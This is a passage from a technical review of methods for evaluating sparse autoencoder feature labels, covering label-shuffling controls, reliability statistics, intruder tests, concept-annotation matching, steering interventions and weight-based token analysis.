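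### What to report with a score

Shuffling the labels is the simplest control. The scorer repeats the test with each feature's label replaced by another feature's, and any score above chance that remains can't come from the right label. For clusters, the source of the replacements matters. A label about Python will fail on any cooking feature, but replacing "chopping and peeling" with "boiling and draining", from the same cluster, tests whether the members' labels add information beyond the cluster's name. If the score hardly drops, the members' labels add little.

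Scores are more informative when the inactive passages are harder to distinguish from the active ones. Suppose a feature is active only on recipes, the scorer applies every label perfectly, and 5% of random web passages contain some other kind of instructions. With the label "instructions", the scorer accepts all the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.975. If half of the inactive passages came from furniture manuals and similar texts instead, the scorer would wrongly accept about 52% of the inactive passages, and balanced accuracy would fall to 0.74.

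Inactive passages in fuzzing should also have the same pattern of marks as active ones. Chen suggests copying the marks from a randomly chosen active passage. Any rule that uses only the marks would then return "yes" equally often for both kinds, so $a = b$ and its expected balanced accuracy is 0.5. Chen worked this out mathematically but did not build such a test set.

Averaging over several draws of passages improves reliability at a predictable rate. If one draw has an ICC of $\rho$ and the errors are independent, the average of $m$ draws has a reliability of

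$$R_m = \frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Reaching 0.75 on Pythia would take six draws for fuzzing and fourteen for detection, and on Apertus detection would take forty. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to rank individual features, though using more passages per draw should also help.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that papers report the collection of text, how the passages were selected, the number of draws, the exact explainer and at least one measure of stability. They suggest an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap between top lists of at least twice the chance level. The overlap threshold is too lenient, because top-ten lists from 250 features share 0.4 features on average by chance, so pairs of lists could pass while sharing an average of only 0.8. Reporting the number of shared features would be clearer.

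Papers should also report the best score that a rule can reach without the label, as Chen recommends. If a paper claims that training found real features, it should also report the score of a partly random SAE. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is less convincing when a rule that only counts marks or checks a position scores 0.98.

Most of these controls need only a sample of the dictionary. Running detection on 250 features with five draws, once with the right labels and once with shuffled ones, takes 2,500 scores. These would cost about $15 at the price Paulo and colleagues estimated for Llama 3.1 70B. Testing a rule that ignores the label costs almost nothing.

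## Tests with known concepts and interventions

Automated scores measure how well a label predicts activations, so they depend on the label's wording. Researchers can avoid this by testing whether an unrelated example can be spotted among a feature's examples, comparing features with concepts that people have annotated, changing feature activations and observing the model's output, or examining the model's weights. These checks test different claims, since the name "cooking" can mean that the features are active on text about cooking, that they make the model write about cooking, or that the model uses the cluster as a unit.

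### Finding the intruder

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the word-intrusion task for topic models, which group the words in a collection of documents into topics. People saw six words in random order, the five most probable words from one topic and one intruder, and picked the word that didn't belong. Most people spot "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". They can only guess when the words are "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", because these have nothing in common.

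The intruder was always improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it wouldn't stand out just for being rare. Eight people answered each item, and a topic's score was the share who found the intruder. The topic model that generally predicted unseen text best produced the topics on which people did worst. Wrong answers were useful too. For one topic about politics, seven of the eight people picked "taxis", one of the topic's own words.

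Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the task to SAE features from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. The reader sees four passages that activate a feature, with the active tokens marked, and one passage that doesn't. The four activating passages all come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths. The intruder activates some other feature, and it has about as many marks as the rest, placed on random tokens. An item for feature B of the invented cooking cluster might look like this:

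| | Passage, with marked tokens in bold |
|---|---|
| 1 | "**Peel** the carrots and **slice** them thinly." |
| 2 | "**Chop** the onions before heating the oil." |
| 3 | "**Slice** the bread while it is still warm." |
| 4 | "The minister resigned **on** Tuesday after the vote." |
| 5 | "**Peel** and **chop** two ripe mangoes." |

Guessing would find the intruder, passage 4, 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features and found it 65% of the time. If they guessed at random whenever they saw no pattern, they recognised the pattern in about 56% of items. Their accuracy was 78% for passages from the strongest tenth. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

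When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, and the people mostly did better. This suggests that the model wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see. Two people's scores on a smaller set of 40 features correlated at 0.87, but they judged only three to five items per feature.

The random marks may weaken the test because a reader can spot the intruder by noticing that "on" is an odd word to mark, without understanding what the other four passages have in common. Marks gave away the answers in a similar way in the fuzzing tests that Chen audited. Marking tokens in the intruder that activate some other feature would remove this clue.

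Paulo and Belrose also tried items in which all five passages activated the feature but one came from a different range of activation strengths. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a very weakly activating passage among very strong ones 51% of the time, so the meaning of many features seems to change with strength. When the model looked for a strongly activating passage among weak ones, its accuracy fell to about 13%, worse than guessing. Perhaps the weak passages were so varied that the strong one looked the most typical.

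The intruder test doesn't involve names. Readers will find passage 4 whether they would have called feature B "cooking", "instructions" or "knife work". A well-chosen intruder could in principle separate these names, but a passage can be an intruder only if the feature is inactive on it. The researcher would have to run "She had peeled the carrots before he woke" through the model first, and if the feature is inactive there, that result already shows that "cooking" is too broad, before any reader takes the test. So the test is best used to find features that have no pattern to name, before anyone spends time on them, and researchers still have to write and check names for the rest.

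### Hiding an outside feature in a cluster

The task extends to clusters if the reader sees features instead of passages. These are the token lists of four members of the cooking cluster and one feature from outside it:

- stir, whisk, fold
- boil, simmer, drain
- tighten, screw, attach
- chop, slice, peel
- rinse, soak, season

Suppose a cluster could be named either "instructions" or "cooking", and readers are asked to find an outsider, a feature that doesn't belong to it. If the outsider is a feature for furniture manuals, a reader who thinks of the cluster as "cooking" has a reason to reject it, but one who thinks of it as "instructions" doesn't. The reverse is true if the outsider is a feature for "oven, saucepan, recipe". If readers find both outsiders, the members share something narrower than either name, such as "cooking instructions". Readers would also find a feature for football,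 but that would show only that the cluster isn't a random mixture. The outsider should therefore come from a neighbouring cluster and have a clear pattern of its own.

The accuracy also gives a rough idea of how many members don't belong. Suppose a share $p$ of a large cluster are misfits, and the reader picks at random among the lists that look out of place. The expected accuracy with four random members and one outsider is

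$$\frac{1-(1-p)^5}{5p}$$

If each item shows four cluster members and one outsider, and readers guess among the ones that don't fit, they would pick the outsider 82% of the time when a tenth of the cluster's members are misfits, 55% when 30% are, and 39% when half are. Ten items would cover all forty members of the cooking cluster. Members that several readers mistake for the outsider, like "taxis" in the politics topic, are worth inspecting.

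Unlike in the original task, readers should be free to use any pattern they notice. Chang and colleagues told people to attend to the meanings of words and ignore spelling and grammar, but many SAE features respond to these.

A cluster that passes has a theme people can recognise, and any name that describes what activates the cluster requires one. Passing isn't evidence that the model uses the cluster as a unit, since people can easily recognise a group of kitchen verbs even if the model never uses them as one.

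### Matching features to annotated concepts

If people have already recorded which concepts each example contains, researchers can compare features with those records. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used two collections of real images, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activations. One collection has photographs of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as the colour and pattern of each body part, and the other has everyday scenes with the objects labelled.

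For each attribute, the researchers looked for features that were active on the images with that attribute and inactive on the rest, as measured by F1. Because SAEs often split a concept across several features, the researchers also let up to three features represent one attribute, which counts as present if any of them is active. Suppose that, of ten images, images 1 to 5 show a spotted breast. A feature active on images 1, 2 and 3 has an F1 of 0.75, and one active on images 4, 5 and 6 has an F1 of 0.5. Together they cover all five images with one false positive, for an F1 of 0.91.

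This way of combining features suits a concept that has been split into varieties, but not Klotz and colleagues' example of "striped belly" being split into a feature for stripes and one for bellies. Both features would have to be active to indicate a striped belly, but the procedure accepts either.

A good match may be a coincidence, since attributes tend to occur together. For example, a feature for water would match "webbed feet" well. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute, for example by changing a bird's breast from solid to spotted while keeping its pose and background. In the everyday scenes, they removed one kind of object, such as umbrellas. They checked the edits with a classifier and by eye.

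They then measured how the matched features responded:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether any feature matched to the added attribute is active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" features switch on 60 times and off 5 times, while the "solid" features switch on 10 times and off 40 times. Then $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.55, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30, and the score is 0.85.

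The score fell to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. It therefore distinguishes trained SAEs from random baselines better than many automated label scores, which can be high even when much of the SAE is close to random.

The main finding is that increasing dictionary size can improve an SAE's match with the annotations while weakening its response to the edits. Klotz and colleagues trained four SAE designs with between 128 and 4,096 features. On the bird photographs, the TopK design's match improved up to 2,048 features, but its response to the edits peaked early and then dropped sharply. On everyday scenes, the match improved with size in all four designs and then levelled off, while the response to edits eventually declined in three of them. In the fourth, the Matryoshka design, the response improved up to 2,048 features but was lower overall. The researchers recommend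 moderate sizes.

A plausible reason is that a larger dictionary contains more features that match an attribute by chance. The matching score of an untrained SAE also rises with size, and the researchers subtracted that baseline, but this may not remove every chance match. Their dictionary sizes are a poor guide for language models, because even the largest is small by the standards of language-model SAEs, and a collection of bird photographs contains far fewer concepts than ordinary text. More generally, a better match with annotations doesn't guarantee that features follow the concept when it changes.

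Matching checks the claim about what activates a feature, and F1 accounts for both specificity and sensitivity. In text, the edited pairs would be easy to write. For example, "Fold in the egg whites" and "Fold in the loose corners" are both commands, but only the first is about cooking.

These tests require people to annotate examples instead of reading features, which is worthwhile if the same annotations will be used to compare many features or dictionaries. The tests can also miss a good name if the list of concepts leaves it out. If the annotators recorded "cooking" but not "instructions", the cluster may match "cooking" well and nobody will notice that "instructions" could also describe it.

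### Amplifying and suppressing a named group

To amplify or suppress a group of features, a researcher multiplies their strengths $f_i$ by a number $m$ and watches the output. If the features have decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_i$, this turns the activation $\mathbf{h}$ into

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (m-1)\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Setting $m$ to 0 suppresses the group, and setting it to 2 doubles it. In the toy dictionary from the beginning, feature 2 has decoder vector (0, 1) and strength 0.8 on the activation (2, 1). Suppressing the feature changes the activation to (2, 0.2), and doubling it gives (2, 1.8).

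Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the edit should start from the original activation. If the researcher instead passes on the SAE's reconstruction without feature 2, the model receives (1.8, 0), and its output may change partly because the reconstruction was imperfect.

Patel and colleagues tested the groups their pipeline made for the intermediate place in the capitals prompts, such as Texas in the question about Dallas. Suppressing such a group lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling the group raised it. This happened on prompts the model originally answered correctly and on prompts it got wrong.

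The effect of doubling is the more convincing result, because almost any damage to a model can make the right answer less likely but would rarely make it more likely. Together, the two results are good evidence that these groups influence the answer.

These effects are weaker evidence for the name "Texas". A group that promotes the word "Austin" would produce the same effects, and so might a group for Southern cities. To test the name, the researcher needs an intervention whose expected result depends on which name is correct. If the group represents Texas, doubling its activation on a question about the state's largest city should favour "Houston", whereas a group that promotes "Austin" should still favour "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with the California features from another prompt should change the model's answer for the capital to Sacramento.

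Patel and colleagues report no control groups for these interventions in their main text. Several comparisons would help:

| Control | Example for the "Texas" group | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Null edit | Multiply the strengths by 1 | The procedure itself changes the output |
| Random group of matching size and strength | Other features active on the same prompt | Any change this large has the same effect |
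| Related group | Features for Southern states in general | A broader or neighbouring name fits as well |
| Unrelated questions | Ask for the capital of France | The edit affects answers in general |
| Natural strengths | Use strengths recorded on other prompts | The effect needs an unnatural activation |

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend all of these except the related group, which matters mainly for testing a name. The random groups are easy to add. If the real group has a larger effect on a prompt than each of 19 random groups, the permutation p-value for that prompt is 1/20, or 0.05.

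### When the effect doesn't match the name

An intervention can also make a correct name look wrong, because a feature may promote a different concept from the one that activates it. *From Input to Output* used an automated agent to describe separately what activates a feature and what the feature promotes when amplified. Among 215 Gemma-2-2B features for which both descriptions passed the study's tests, the two descriptions did not express the same concept in 70.7% of cases.

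Most of the differences between what activates a feature and what it promotes make sense. One feature is active on words about tourism and promotes destinations such as "Malibu" and "Kauai". Another is active on terms for currencies and promotes countries. In 7% of features, there was no clear connection. For example, one feature is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The researchers sorted the pairs of descriptions with a language model's help, so the exact shares are uncertain, but such differences are evidently common.

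Someone who named the tourism feature from the passages that activate it and then amplified it would see a list of places. "Tourism" could still describe what activates the feature, but "place names" would better describe its effect. Researchers should write down the expected output before running the experiment, because otherwise they can explain almost any result afterwards as a natural association with the name.

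Even an effect that matches the prediction doesn't prove that the model normally works this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample found by Makelov and colleagues. In a simplified version, an activation has two entries. The "state" entry is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, but nothing later in the model uses it. The "dormant" entry is always 0 on real text, but the model would answer "Austin" if it rose to 1.

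A researcher edits a California prompt along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, giving it the value that a Texas prompt has in that direction. The activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model answers "Austin". This does not show that the direction carries the state, because the answer changed through the dormant entry, which plays no part in the model's usual answers.

A suppression test can also miss a group that the model normally uses. If the model has two routes to the same answer, suppressing a group on one route may leave the answer unchanged.

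Interventions are the most direct test of whether a group affects the output as its name suggests. They can also support the claim that the group is a unit of the model, but only if we also show how the group affects later steps. In the capitals example, suppressing "Texas" should weaken the features that promote "Austin" before it changes the answer. People still have to choose the rival names, the prompts and the controls.

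### Reading promoted tokens from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) classifies features without running any text through the model. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. Comparing a feature's decoder vector with the same token vectors gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are those the feature most directly promotes.

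Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if it passes three criteria:

- The ten most promoted tokens have similar spellings, as measured by how many single-letter changes turn one into another.
- The model's own vectors for those ten tokens have a high average cosine similarity.
- The scores of the top hundred tokens have low entropy, which means that a few tokens stand out from the rest.

Under the spelling criterion, "peel" and "peels" have a similarity of 0.8 because they differ by one letter out of five, while "carrot" and "bean" have a similarity of 0. The criterion therefore favours features that promote variants of a single word. A feature with a broader theme, such as one that promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", can still pass. But a feature that promotes the names of vegetables could easily fail, even though a reader would understand it at once.

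None of the three measures has a natural cutoff. Liu and Deng used the median of each measure at a layer two thirds of the way through the model, then applied those cutoffs to every layer. They also tried looser and stricter percentiles. The table gives the average share of features that pass all three criteria:

| Model | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.4% | 24.0% | 9.9% |
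| Gemma-2-9B | 50.5% | 25.6% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4% | 20.8% | 6.9% |

The claim that about a quarter of Gemma's features are semantic thus depends mostly on the cutoff, but the differences between layers barely change with it. In both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again near the end. In Llama, it climbs from almost zero to over 50%.

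Liu and Deng had Llama-3-70B judge whether a feature's top five tokens shared one meaning, and its answers agreed well with the three criteria (average kappa 0.83). However, they tested only features that passed all three criteria or failed all three. Agreement would probably be lower on features that passed only one or two.

They also suppressed individual features on real text, pairing each semantic feature with a control that failed all three criteria, was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of about the same length. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, suppressing the semantic feature changed the model's score for that feature's top token more than suppressing the control did. This is expected, since the token came from the semantic feature's own list, but it confirms that the weights predict the effect even after later layers have processed the activation,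 at least on the passages where the feature is strongest.

This method offers a quick check of the claim about a cluster's output. A researcher can list the tokens that each of forty members promotes and see whether they share a theme. A person still has to read the lists, name the effect, and confirm that name with an intervention.

Liu and Deng also compared encoder vectors with input token vectors, which can help show what activates a feature. In Llama, many features pass this version of the test in the early layers, but almost none do after the first third of the model. Late features often depend on context that no single input token can supply, so researchers still need to read passages to interpret them.

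A feature that promotes no clear set of tokens may still have an important effect. Liu and Deng identified features that affect attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses. Suppressing one of these features typically changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much as suppressing a matched control. If a cluster contains many such features, its promoted tokens may look meaningless, and a name for its effect would have to describe which earlier tokens the model uses.
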